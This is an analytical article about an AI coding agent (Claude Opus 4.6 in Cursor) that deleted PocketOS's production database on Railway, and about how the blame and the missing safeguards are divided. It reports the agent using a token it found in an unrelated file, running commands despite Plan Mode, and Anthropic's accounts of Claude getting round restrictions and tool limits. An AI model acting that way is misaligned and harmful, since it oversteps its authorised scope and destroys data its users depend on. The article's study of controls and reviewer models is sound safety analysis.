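Customers had been reporting such faults since at least November 2025. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user reported that the agent had carried out an unfinished plan and created about 50 files while they were away from their desk. The user was told that the team knew of the problem and was working on it. A reply to a similar report from that month, *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, called the problem "a confirmed bug".

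In another thread, *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a user complained that Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept changing files before they had approved the plan. The reply blamed a bug with "model-specific behavior" and recommended switching to Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5. This suggests that Plan Mode relied heavily on the model to refrain from editing, since the choice of model would hardly have mattered if Cursor's software had taken away the editing tools.

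Crane's December 2025 quotation is genuine. In a reply in *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, a member of Cursor's team wrote of "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". The employee distinguished this complaint from the November one, in which the session had begun executing a plan without confirmation. This time, the agent had apparently run commands while Plan Mode was still on. The employee acknowledged the bug based on the user's description, before any investigation.

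The thread *I can't believe this bug is back again* describes the case closest to PocketOS, involving the same model, Opus 4.6, and a version of Cursor built on 9 April 2026. The agent asked the user about the scope of a plan, took the answer as permission to start, and asked Cursor's software to switch modes. The software reported that the user had rejected the switch, but then told the agent that it was now in Agent mode. The agent did no damage because the user stepped in before it changed any files.

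In that case, the model misread an answer as approval, and Cursor's software failed to enforce a refusal. The user also found an instruction in Cursor's prompt to "be proactive" about switching to the best mode, which conflicts with an instruction to stay in the current mode. Cursor replied that the contradiction between the rejection and the switch was the most valuable part of the report. It advised turning off automatic mode switching and adding "stay in plan mode" to answers, which it admitted was "a bit of a hack".

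Cursor could not give a date for a fix. A copy of *I can't believe this bug is back again* from 29 April includes that reply, so the bug was probably still open when the PocketOS agent deleted the database five days earlier. The bug would explain only part of what happened, because leaving Plan Mode lets an agent start acting, but the sandbox and approval settings should still apply to each command.

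Cursor may be able to settle the question. In the same thread, its representative said that each agent message has an ID, which engineers can use to retrieve a trace of the tools the agent ran, their order and the prompts it received. The trace would include much of what is missing from the public account, including the mode. But Cursor does not keep traces for customers who turn on Privacy Mode, and Crane has not said whether PocketOS had done so, so it is unclear whether Cursor has a trace of the deletion.

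### What Anthropic had published

Anthropic described this kind of failure in its March post on Claude Code's auto mode, about a month before the PocketOS deletion. The company therefore already knew that its models sometimes used credentials nobody had given them for the task.

Anthropic's post was far from a warning to PocketOS, because it was about Anthropic's own coding agent and a customer using Claude through Cursor had little reason to read it. The protections that Anthropic built into Claude Code also did not come with the model when Cursor ran it. Cursor wrote in its documentation that the safety systems of model companies "are not security boundaries" and told customers to add their own controls. Those systems mostly look for harmful requests and code, but an order to delete a storage volume is ordinary when the owner wants it.

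Crane had stressed that he was using Anthropic's flagship model. According to TechRepublic, Opus 4.6 was the flagship only until mid-April, so the label was slightly out of date by the 24th. This barely weakens his argument, because he was still paying for one of the strongest models available and there is no evidence that its successor would have asked for confirmation.

Anthropic has since published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from 9 October, which describes four kinds of behaviour in which its models exceeded their instructions. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web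 pages.

Some of these cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, though it described the real-world impact as minimal. It considered the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

In both the restricted-data case and the PocketOS deletion, a model met a barrier and found a way round it instead of reporting the problem. None of the report's four categories is the destruction of a customer's data, however, and the report covers only Anthropic's own tests and internal use. Anthropic evidently publishes embarrassing behaviour by Claude when it happens in-house, but it has not published a similar account of PocketOS, perhaps because the relevant records belong to Cursor and its customer.

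### What Cursor changed later

Within about two months of the deletion, Cursor changed how its agent gets permission to act. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, recorded on 23 June that a setting called Auto-review had become the documented default. A later version of Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* dates the choice of modes to version 3.6. Cursor is not known to have connected the change with PocketOS, and may have planned it long before the deletion.

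Under Auto-review, commands on the allowlist run immediately, and other terminal commands run in the sandbox where possible. A second AI model checks the rest. According to one version of Cursor's *Run Modes*, that model is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the substitute. Customers can describe in plain English the kinds of action they always want to review themselves.

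Another version of Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends Auto-review to people who want fewer prompts. Cursor had previously told users that it would ask them before running a command outside the sandbox. Now a model can make that decision, which partly loosens the safeguard. The change may give less protection to users who read every prompt and more to those who click "approve" out of habit.

Auto-review might well have caught the PocketOS command. The sandbox should have blocked the request to Railway, and if the agent had tried to run the command outside it, the reviewing model would have had good reason to flag the name "volumeDelete". A separate model that only checks commands is a better second safeguard than another written rule for the agent. But its judgement can still be wrong, and preferences written in plain English are only instructions to it. Tech Dev Notes recorded that Cursor now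 described both the allowlist and the reviewing model as best-effort guardrails, not "hard security boundaries".

Cursor still offers "Run Everything", which it now describes as a choice for people who "accept the risk". PocketOS could use it today in the same way it could have in April.

SpaceX has since bought Cursor, completing the purchase in August for $60 billion, according to iClarified's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of AI Code Editor Cursor* (2026). Any statement Cursor made about PocketOS now would come from a company with a different owner.

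### What the silence shows

Reading the companies' silence as an admission would be a mistake. Crane had announced that he was talking to lawyers, a common reason for a company to say nothing. Cursor may also have been reluctant to tell millions of readers that a wronged customer had switched off its protections. Anthropic had even less reason to speak, since Crane had left his case against the model for another article.

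Railway published an account of the incident even though it faced the same lawyers. By then it had recovered the data and changed its API, so it could present itself as part of the solution. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had a similar recovery or fix to announce.

Cursor and Anthropic have not answered Crane's charge that Cursor advertised more safety than it delivered, or Railway's description of the agent as a "rogue customer AI". Cursor could have contested the charge by explaining which of its controls were on, and Anthropic could have contested the description by explaining why Claude behaved as it did.

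That left Crane and Railway to argue in public, mainly about tokens and backups. Neither had much reason to ask how the agent ran a command that Cursor's default settings should have interrupted. The answer might have embarrassed Crane, and Railway presumably could not see his Cursor settings.

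## Was PocketOS itself to blame?

Many developers thought Crane's post left out the main culprit, PocketOS itself. Brendan Eich, who created the programming language JavaScript, wrote that the case "shows multiple human errors". Remy Porter went through the details in *Empty Pockets*, an article for The Daily WTF, which collects stories of software gone wrong. Porter wrote "It's also a PocketOS failure" in response to Crane's description of the event as a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure.

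The critics made six main charges, some based on Crane's own words and others on guesses about the company's inner workings, which outsiders could not see.

| Charge | What is established | What critics inferred | Crane's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could read a powerful token | The token was in a file on the user's machine | PocketOS had put it in its shared code | Later accepted responsibility for exposing it |
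| Nobody checked what the token could do | Crane did not know it could delete volumes | A check would have led him to a safe token | Blamed Railway for giving no warning |
| No recent backup outside Railway | The newest backup he could find was three months old | PocketOS had once made regular backups and stopped | Blamed Railway's backup design |
| Staging and production not separated | An agent working in staging could reach a token that worked in production | One volume held both sets of data | Reportedly said that the keys were separate |
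| Commands ran without review | The command reached Railway | PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval prompts | Reportedly said that Plan Mode was on |
| The post-mortem accepted no fault | The post names no failure by PocketOS | Crane had learned nothing | Later took some responsibility |

### The token in the file

Nobody disputes that the agent could read a token that allowed it to delete production data. Crane wrote that he had created the token himself. In his defence, he argued that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

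Porter answered that even a key for domain settings should not be left where an agent can find it. He was right, since removing a company's web domain can take its service offline, though an outage is easier to repair than a lost database.

He also wrote that PocketOS had put the token in source control, the shared history of a project's code. That is an inference, since Crane mentioned only an unrelated file and Railway mentioned only a token on the user's machine. If the token had been in source control, everyone with access to the code would have received a copy.

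Keeping secrets away from a coding agent is harder than many critics implied. One Hacker News commenter ran Claude Code in a restricted environment, with access only to chosen folders, and asked it to find its own API key. It took a couple of minutes to find the key, which was in a folder the program seemed to need to work. The commenter deleted that key and carried on with a new one, admitting that the problem remained. PocketOS's lapse was probably common, which makes it easier to forgive, but the lapse still contributed to the deletion.

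The charge about permissions is weaker. Porter tried creating a project token and found that Railway never asked what the token should be allowed to do. Its scope depended on where in the dashboard he created it. This supports Crane's complaint that Railway gave no warning. But Porter also wrote that the first thing he does with any new credential is work out how to limit it, and Crane evidently had not done that.

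If Crane had checked, he might not have found a safe token. 0xsikipon writes in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that even project tokens, Railway's narrowest type, can create and delete volumes. The post may describe the API after April, but if project tokens had the same permissions in April, checking would have helped only by persuading Crane to keep the token somewhere safer.

### The three-month-old backup

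The criticism of PocketOS's backups would apply even if no AI had been involved, because a company can also lose its database through a fire, a billing dispute or a typing error. If PocketOS had kept a nightly copy with another company, it would have been missing at most about a day of bookings that weekend instead of three months.

The usual advice is the "3-2-1" rule of keeping three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different location. Ibrahim Diallo criticised Crane in a blog post, *AI Didn't Delete Your Database, You Did*, and one of his readers asked why their "old cat photos" were better protected than PocketOS's entire business.

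Porter took the old backup as a sign that PocketOS had once made copies outside Railway and then stopped. A reader of The Daily WTF replied that it showed only that someone had once copied the data out of Railway's production system, perhaps for a test or analysis. The reader's explanation assumes less, but it leaves PocketOS at least as much at fault, since the company may never have had a backup routine of its own.

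Crane argued in his defence that Railway advertised its backups as protection and "buried" the warning that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. Another of Diallo's readers pointed out that the same documentation page described backups as "a newer feature that is still under development". Crane himself told Railway's customers to check whether its backups were their only copy, and said "they shouldn't be". He did not say that PocketOS had made this mistake.

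PocketOS got its data back from Railway, which held better copies than PocketOS did. Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, a short summary that links to Crane's X account, puts the final loss at 46 minutes of data, while Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS recovered all of it. Crane clearly did not know on Saturday that Railway could do this, so the recovery is not evidence that PocketOS had planned well.

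### Did one volume serve both staging and production?

Several Hacker News commenters stated as fact that PocketOS kept its staging and production data on the same volume. Someone with almost forty years in the technology industry made a similar claim in The Orcasonian's *Rogue AI Agent Goes Haywire, Deletes Company's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* and concluded that the loss was "entirely a HUMAN failure".

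This was an inference from two facts. An agent working in staging had deleted production data, and it wrote afterwards that it had not checked whether the volume's ID was "shared across environments". But the agent could have picked the ID of a separate production volume by mistake.

Even a shared ID would not prove that the data was mixed, because a Railway volume can apparently keep separate data for each environment. According to *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a forum thread started by mattijsdp, Railway's API once created an instance of a new volume in every environment when a request did not specify an environment. Railway removed that behaviour as unsafe, then restored it because another tool depended on it.

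Customers can end up with this arrangement through ordinary use. In *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, a customer wanted to remove a staging database left over from duplicating an environment. The customer could not tell whether this would also delete the live database, and asked Railway before deleting anything.

If PocketOS had the same arrangement, it had separated its data the way Railway provided, but a single command could still have deleted both copies. Most of the blame for that would belong to Railway. If PocketOS ran both environments from one database, the critics would be right. Crane has not published enough about his set-up to show which was the case.

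The agent was working in staging, but that did not keep it away from production. Clauday relays a defence, apparently Crane's, that PocketOS clearly separated its staging and production keys. The token in the unrelated file undid that separation because it worked in every environment.

### Was anyone reviewing the agent's commands?

Porter wrote that PocketOS had turned off Cursor's protections. A Hacker News commenter wrote that the agent was in "YOLO mode", slang for letting it run everything without asking. Neither could have known this, because someone at PocketOS may instead have approved the command, or Cursor's controls may have failed. Porter also relied on Cursor's approval rules for MCP tools, but the agent sent its command with curl.

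Crane does appear to have claimed that the agent was in Plan Mode. A second Hacker News commenter quoted a post from his X account that said so and added that the agent "wasn't autonomous". If he was right, Cursor is mainly to blame on this point, but the post is only his word, and he may not have noticed if the software had switched modes.

Clauday takes the defence further, describing Crane as a senior developer who reviewed every line, had automated tests for everything and sent changes only to a development version. These habits help catch faulty code before customers see it. But a curl command takes effect as soon as it runs, without going through code review, so PocketOS could have followed all of these practices and still had no check on commands.

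Other critics suspected that PocketOS was "vibe coded", meaning that AI had written its software with little human review. Diallo thought so, and a Hacker News commenter pointed to broken features on the company's website. The evidence is poor, and even if they were right it would make little difference, because the agent deleted the data through Railway's API, not through a bug in PocketOS's product.

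### The post-mortem

The last charge can be checked against Crane's post, which has sections on Cursor's failure and Railway's failures but none on PocketOS's. In *Bad Vibes*, Goudet Alvim (2026) wrote that Crane should be "ashamed", above all for trying to "offload the responsibility" onto an AI. *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (2026) was milder, accepting the blame placed on Cursor, Claude and Railway but objecting that Crane had left himself out.

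One Hacker News commenter defended the post as a warning to other customers rather than a public reflection. A user named jeremyccrane, apparently Crane himself, replied to critics in the same discussion that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, had trusted the backups of a widely used company, and "thought we had protected all API keys". With that last point he came close to conceding the charge about the token, since PocketOS had not protected that key.

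O'Reilly's commentary asked readers to give Crane "a lot of leeway" and guessed that the people mocking PocketOS had never felt the panic of such an incident. Crane was also writing after he had contacted a lawyer but before he had his data back, so he had little reason to volunteer his own mistakes.

The omission is a reason to doubt Crane's account of what caused the deletion, but a humbler post would not have prevented it. One reader of The Daily WTF called generative AI a "blame sink" that lets all the humans involved deny responsibility. That description fits Railway's phrase "rogue customer AI" better than it fits Crane's post, which mostly blamed companies.

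### How much could PocketOS take on trust?

Crane's defenders argued that customers have to be able to rely on what companies advertise. One of them corrected Diallo, who had asked why PocketOS had an API that could delete its production database, by pointing out that the API was Railway's and PocketOS was "just a client". The same reader said the real fault lay with companies "marketing false promises". On Hacker News, a commenter admitted not knowing exactly how Amazon achieves its advertised storage reliability, but argued that "at some point you have to trust vendors".

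Another of Diallo's readers asked which of Railway's promises had been false, since its terms of service offer no guarantee against data loss. The terms may matter in a contract dispute, but customers also base their expectations on what a company publicises. Railway had publicised a 48-hour grace period for deletions, though it warned in its API documentation that deleting a volume through the API was permanent.

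This defence answers some charges better than others. PocketOS had no plan to delete volumes through the API, so it had little reason to look up whether such a deletion could be undone. But its business depended on its backups, which gave it good reason to read the page about them. Blame for the token is less clear. Railway should have stated plainly what the token could do, but Crane was creating a credential for a live system and could have looked it up.

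The argument also applies to PocketOS as a seller. Rental firms relied on PocketOS much as PocketOS relied on Railway, and they could not inspect its tokens or backups. One of Diallo's readers said the company advertised its software as "the world's most advanced". Crane wrote that the failures had reached "people who had no idea any of it was possible". Those people had bought a booking system from PocketOS, and PocketOS was responsible for keeping a usable copy of their bookings, regardless of any complaint it had against Railway.

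### Could a careful person have made the same mistake?

A person could have deleted the wrong volume, as antjanlaban had done eleven days earlier with the same API command. A reader of The Daily WTF who works in support at a cloud storage company described an "astonishing" number of emails from customers who had deleted all their data and backups, or whose AI had done so.

In a Railway forum thread opened by sungkhum, one reply said that customers "should be fine" if they did not leave a production key in a random file. That was too optimistic, because antjanlaban's loss came from choosing the wrong volume.

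Diallo recalled that in 2010 he meant to delete a duplicate folder but instead deleted the main copy of his employer's code. The lead developer reversed the deletion with one command, then had Diallo write a script so that nobody could repeat the mistake. Diallo concluded that people should not blame their tools. But his mistake did little damage because his tool could undo the deletion, which Railway's API could not do.

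This defence helps PocketOS on the deletion but not on the backups, because companies keep extra copies in case a careful person deletes the wrong thing.

### Is blaming the developer the wrong frame?

Some people, including on Reddit's AI_Agents forum, argued that the problem shouldn't be framed as the developer's fault when no person or other safeguard reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. Clauday similarly argued that every protection failed at once because nobody had required a separate confirmation for deleting data.

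This argument has a lot of merit, because telling thousands of developers to be more careful will not stop all of them from making mistakes, and constant approval prompts wear people down. One reader of The Daily WTF complained that Claude would ask permission to create a temporary file and then ask again to read it. Diallo's employer responded to his mistake by changing the process, which probably prevented more accidents than punishing him would have.

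But PocketOS may have had a review layer available. Cursor offered one, though no outsider has been able to check whether it was switched on that Friday.

The argument also shifts the blame rather than removing it. If a junior employee at a large company runs a bad command, it is reasonable to ask why managers had no check in place. But Crane ran PocketOS and created the token himself, so he may well have been both the developer and the person responsible for adding a review layer. Railway shares that responsibility, because it could have delayed API deletions before the loss, as it did within days afterward.

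### At fault, or solely at fault?

A company is at fault for a loss if it did something a reasonably careful company would not have done, and this contributed to the loss. It is solely at fault only if nobody else was at fault too. Evidence that PocketOS was at fault is therefore not evidence that it was solely at fault. The agent could not have used PocketOS's token to delete the volume if the company had kept the token elsewhere, but Crane could also have restored the volume the same afternoon if Railway had delayed the deletion.

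Many commenters moved from one claim to the other without noticing. One wrote on Hacker News that "despite Cursors or Railways failure, the blame is entirely on the author", accepting that both companies had failed but assigning them none of the blame. Ed Zitron, a writer known for criticizing the AI industry, called Crane's post "a scathing indictment of AI and also 100% this guy's fault". He may have been joking, but the post can't be an indictment of AI if Crane deserves all the blame.

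The Orcasonian does the same thing less obviously when it calls the loss "entirely a HUMAN failure." People, not the model, may have been responsible, but people also designed Railway's API and Cursor's approval settings. Eich referred to "multiple human errors" without saying whose they were, so his remark is also compatible with blaming PocketOS, Railway and Cursor.

Another Hacker News commenter compared Crane to a pilot who flies into a mountain on autopilot, and called such a crash pilot error "every single time". Aviation is a poor example, because accident investigators examine how the autopilot behaved and what warnings it gave as well as the pilot's decisions, and they often report several causes.

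Some critics of PocketOS also found fault with Railway. One Hacker News commenter thought the loss was Crane's fault "considerably more than it is Railway's" but still wanted hosting companies to delay deletions, because users will delete things by accident however many warnings they see. Porter was harsh about PocketOS, but he also criticised Railway's tokens and its deletion of backups, and wrote that a disaster is never one person's or one vendor's fault.

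A reader of The Daily WTF observed that people who get hurt have nearly always made some mistake, if only by being where someone else's mistake could hurt them. The mistakes critics found at PocketOS were more serious than that. Crane could have moved the token and arranged a nightly backup without help from Cursor or Railway, though he could not have added a delay to Railway's API.

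## Were missing controls the real cause?

Some commentators thought the argument over whether to blame the agent or the founder missed the point, because a barrier in the right place would have made both their mistakes harmless. Jason Priebe of the law firm Seyfarth Shaw made this case most directly. His article of 6 May, *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* (Priebe, 2026), answered the headlines about a rogue agent with a list of preventable human and infrastructure failures.

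He argued that AI agents in general, not just Claude, work to finish a task quickly and have no judgement about what an action means for a business. He also thought the lesson had little to do with AI, since an employee or contractor with the same access could have taken the same bad shortcut. In his view, if the story has a villain, "it's not the AI", and companies that deploy agents therefore have to limit what the agents can do.

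Priebe identified four failures: the token had far broader permissions than its job required, Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, the backups were stored with the data they were meant to protect, and nobody had to approve the agent's command. The first three concern Railway's platform, and the last concerns the Cursor installation, whose owner he suspected of "over-reliance or hubris".

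His advice is nevertheless for companies that use agents, not for their hosting companies. He told customers to use narrow permissions, require a person's approval for irreversible actions, check what their hosting company's API allows, keep isolated backups that nobody can alter, log what the agent does, and have a switch to stop it. Crane, by contrast, addressed four of his five demands to the hosting company. Advising customers makes practical sense, because they can't rewrite Railway's API but can keep an agent away from it.

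It works less well as an account of blame. Priebe wrote that responsibility falls on "the governance architecture surrounding these tools", but people at Railway, Cursor and PocketOS chose that architecture. He praised Crane for not simply blaming the AI, but did not mention that Crane had created the token or that PocketOS's own usable backup was three months old.

Some of his facts are wrong too. He wrote that a "single unauthenticated command" destroyed the database, but the command carried a valid token, as his own account of the agent finding a "password" implies. He may have meant that nobody confirmed the command. He repeated Crane's claim that every Railway token had full permissions, although Railway offered narrower ones. He also called the harm irreversible, though he noted in the same article that the data came back. These errors don't refute his argument, but the first matters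 for anyone following his advice, because stronger authentication would not have stopped an agent that held a working token.

### The companies that sell the missing controls

Coder, a company that sells controlled environments for software development, had reached much the same conclusion five days earlier. Its *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026), written by a member of its product marketing team, called the deletion "an execution problem" and not fundamentally a model problem. It listed five failures and matched each to something Coder sells, including isolated workspaces, a firewall for agents and a gateway that logs their actions.

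The firewall is the most relevant of these products. It blocks every internet address that the customer has not permitted, so Coder argued that the agent's request would never have reached the database. That would hold only if PocketOS had not permitted Railway's address. But PocketOS hosted its system on Railway, and an agent working on staging there might well have needed access.

An address filter could not have distinguished the deletion from a harmless request. Railway's API has one public address, and Railway's examples for reading data use the same POST method that the agent used to delete the volume. The requests differ in their bodies, so a firewall would have had to read the body and recognise "volumeDelete". Coder doesn't say in its article whether its product can do this.

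Coder also promised that any damage inside its workspaces would be "contained and reversible". A customer can rebuild a workspace, but that would not restore PocketOS's data, which was in a Railway volume outside any workspace.

The article supports its warning with a survey of 100 engineering organisations. It reports that 69% of organisations run agents under ad hoc or pilot-stage policies, and later that 61% run agents at all. These can't both be percentages of the same group. The 69% may refer only to organisations that already use agents, but Coder doesn't explain.

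ServiceNow's article on PocketOS ends by recommending AI Control Tower, its own product for managing a company's agents. ServiceNow summed up its view as "A prompt is a suggestion. An engineering control is a wall." But it did not explain how Control Tower would have noticed or stopped a command sent from a developer's machine straight to Railway with a stored token.

One of ServiceNow's five lessons, that an agent's permissions should not exceed those of the person deploying it, would have made no difference. The PocketOS agent met that standard because it was using an account token, which allows whatever its owner may do, and Crane was entitled to delete his own company's volume. A useful rule would give the agent less authority than its operator, who needs powers that a routine staging task does not.

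Coder and ServiceNow profit when customers conclude that they lack controls, and a law firm that advises on data security has a similar but weaker interest. But writers with nothing similar to sell gave much the same advice. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Developer’s AI agent nukes live code and backups*, a newsletter for journalists, recommended giving agents very limited permissions and keeping more than one backup. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how insurers could reconstruct losses involving AI, called the failure of control "layered", because the agent could access a token with broad permissions and Railway's storage allowed one command to delete both the database and its backups.

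### Why did the agent try to delete anything?

Missing controls explain why the deletion succeeded, but not why the agent attempted it. Railway's API was already deleting volumes instantly before Friday 24 April, which exposed every customer with an account token. But that day, an agent with a routine task decided to request a deletion.

Anthropic had seen signs of such behaviour. In its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on how the model performed in testing), Anthropic described the model as well aligned overall but noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when it operated a computer. According to The American Bazaar, in some tests the model sent emails without approval, and in others it found and used other users' authentication tokens, including one for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The PocketOS agent worked in a somewhat different setting, by typing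 commands, but it too used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, argues that Anthropic listed these behaviours without investigating what in the training produced them. The remedy it describes, a change to the prompts in Claude Code, would not have reached an agent running in Cursor.

Priebe is right that no current model reliably understands what a deletion means to a business. But models differ greatly in how often they act destructively, so the problem is less fixed than his phrase "a characteristic of the technology itself" suggests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, reports that Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions in production systems 25.0% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

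A second test in the digest includes Opus 4.6, the PocketOS model. It behaved destructively in 40% to 48% of cases, compared with 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview. The testers wrote the start of the model's output and let it continue, so these figures don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A model's maker can evidently reduce the behaviour substantially, but had not eliminated it.

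The comparison with an employee also supports less than Priebe wanted. If a contractor found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a client's storage, the client's managers would have to explain why the key was there, but the contractor would still be blamed for using it. An AI model can't be dismissed or sued, which is a good reason to spend more effort on controls, but its actions are still part of the explanation.

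### Were the guardrails "never there"?

Priebe evidently meant enforced controls in the title of his article. Taken literally, the title is false, because PocketOS had written rules for the agent, Cursor had supplied others, and Priebe himself reported that the agent had admitted violating its safety instructions.

Enforced controls existed at the time, such as the delay in Railway's dashboard and Cursor's sandbox, but none of them stopped this command. The data was eventually recovered from Railway's backups.

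The word "missing" covers different situations. Railway had not built a delay into the part of the API the agent used. PocketOS could have kept copies of its data outside Railway but had no recent one. Priebe stated that the agent's configuration did not require manual approval, but nobody has established what happened to Cursor's approval prompts.

### Which controls would have made a difference?

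A control can prevent the deletion or prevent data loss after it. The table classifies seven controls this way.

| Control | Effect on 24 April | Who could have supplied it | Available that day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token the agent could read | Prevents the deletion, unless the agent finds another credential | PocketOS | Yes |
| A narrowly scoped token | Prevents the deletion if the token covers only staging or only web domains | Railway to offer it, PocketOS to choose it | Staging only: yes. Domains only: no |
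| Human approval of commands | Prevents the deletion if the person notices the danger | Cursor to offer it, PocketOS to keep it on | Yes |
| A confirmation step in the API | May prevent the deletion, depending on its design | Railway | No |
| Delayed deletion | Prevents the loss, if someone notices within 48 hours | Railway | In the dashboard, not for this API command |
| An independent nightly backup | Limits the loss to about a day of data | PocketOS | Yes |
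| A model that stops to ask | Prevents the deletion | Anthropic, with help from Cursor's prompts | Not reliably |

Keeping the token off the machine was the simplest preventive step, and PocketOS could have taken it on its own. Getting a narrower token was harder than Railway's list of options suggests. In *API key with restricted scope*, a forum thread from about 2024, a customer called pascal asked for help because a project token, Railway's narrowest type, would not work. The reply was to "feel free to use an account token", the broadest type. Pascal answered that they would really like a scoped one. The exchange gives some support to Crane's claim that customers had wanted better tokens for years, and it suggests how a careful customer could end up with too much access.

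If PocketOS needed to change the domains of its live service, even the narrowest token that allowed this might have been able to delete the production volume.

Commentators recommended human approval more readily than any other control, but the best evidence on it is discouraging. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

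Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through an automated check, in which a second model reviews what the agent is about to do. The check blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Crane would probably have looked harder at a command that could destroy his own company's data. But the PocketOS command did not obviously target production. It contained the word "volumeDelete" and an ID, and a reviewer who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have assumed, as the agent later said it had, that the volume was a staging one.

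Anthropic's usage data suggests that approval works better when people see fewer requests. Claude Code users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Some of those rejections must have been about the plan's quality rather than its safety. Still, Priebe's narrower proposal, requiring a person's approval only for irreversible actions, is more promising than a prompt for every command.

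The companies that make coding agents have been moving away from constant approval prompts. Cursor has made Auto-review its default and deprecated "Ask Every Time", the mode in which a person approved every command. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and deleting a database is surely one of those.

Priebe also recommended logs that show an agent's actions in real time and a kill switch that stops it instantly. The PocketOS deletion was a single request, so a switch pressed afterward would have been too late. Somebody watching could have intervened earlier, when the agent began looking for a token, but having employees watch an agent that closely removes much of the benefit of using one.

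Logs help after an incident. Coder overstated the problem when it wrote that PocketOS had to rely on the agent's own account of what it had done, since Crane later showed the session log on camera. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* gives a better reason to keep records. The paper's score for the case would be higher if the company had kept linked records of the prompt, the agent's plan, its commands, the credential and the backups.

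If the deletion had been delayed, Crane could have undone it on Friday afternoon, and the rental firms would have had their bookings on Saturday. The delay was also easy for Railway to add, since the dashboard already had one.

A delay protects only against deletion, though. On 14 April, ten days before the PocketOS incident, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) reported on Railway's forum, in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, that three months of production data had been overwritten. Overwriting replaces the data but leaves the volume in place, so there is no deletion to undo.

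A nightly backup would have cut the gap in PocketOS's records from about three months to less than a day. Most people who came to collect cars on Saturday had presumably booked before Friday, so the rental firms would have had their names.

Copying a database to storage elsewhere was a well-known precaution among Railway's customers. In 2025, a user named tlonny worried in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about accidentally wiping production "only to discover backups are gone too". Another user recommended a ready-made template for making such copies. After the PocketOS deletion, a reply in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* named an official Railway template that makes them on a schedule. Railway's guide now describes these copies as "the layer you control end to end".

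After mihaelgirotto01-ai lost data on 14 April, Railway's support bot told the customer that Railway had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves. That does not fit Abdelwahab's later account of off-site copies for every customer. The bot may have been wrong, or the off-site copies may not have suited that request. Either way, a customer who asked in April could be told not to count on the off-site copies.

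Storing a backup in a separate location is not enough if the agent can also get the credentials for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds in spring 2026, almost certainly the PocketOS case. The book says the same credentials gave access to the database and its backups, which fairly describes what PocketOS could see. It also says nobody could recover the backups, but Railway had restored the data in April, before the book appeared in August.

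*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that what is known about containing agents comes from incident reports and individual companies' accounts, and that there is no controlled comparison of the practices it recommends. The judgements in the table have the same weakness, because they are based on how each control works rather than on trials comparing companies with and without it.

The table also shows why "the real cause" is misleading. Several of these controls would each have prevented the loss, so it could happen only because all of those controls were missing. It also required the agent's decision to delete a volume. Calling the missing controls the real cause makes sense as advice about what to fix first, but it doesn't show that the agent's decision mattered less. Controls come first because a company can quickly move a token but cannot retrain Claude.

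### Would an agent simply confirm?

Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete. Many developers thought any such step was pointless. If the API had returned an "Are you sure?" prompt, one wrote, the agent would have answered yes, and if deletion had taken two requests, it would have looked up how to send both. Another concluded that the solution had to be permissions, because agents will automate their way through steps meant to slow them down.

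Nobody knows what this agent would have done if it had been asked to confirm the deletion. One developer pointed out that it might have reconsidered or treated the extra step as part of the job, depending on the model and its instructions. The critics' prediction that it would have gone ahead anyway is more convincing for a bare yes-or-no question than for a confirmation request that gives the agent new information.

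A developer who had built APIs of the second kind said that the first request only returns a list of what the deletion would affect, along with a one-time code. The deletion goes ahead only if a second request includes that code, which stops working if the affected data changes in the meantime.

At PocketOS, such a list could have shown that the volume held the production database. The agent claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and if that is true, the list would have corrected the guess before any harm was done. This kind of confirmation can catch mistakes, but it is a poor defence against overreach. If the volume had really been a staging one, the agent would probably have sent the code and deleted it, even though nobody had asked it to.

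Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud offer **deletion protection** for some databases. When a customer turns it on, the service refuses to delete the database until someone turns it off. The refusal might prompt an agent to reconsider, but an agent whose token has full permissions could turn the protection off with one more request. The critics who said the answer was permissions are therefore right about this control, which is reliable only when the agent's token cannot change it.

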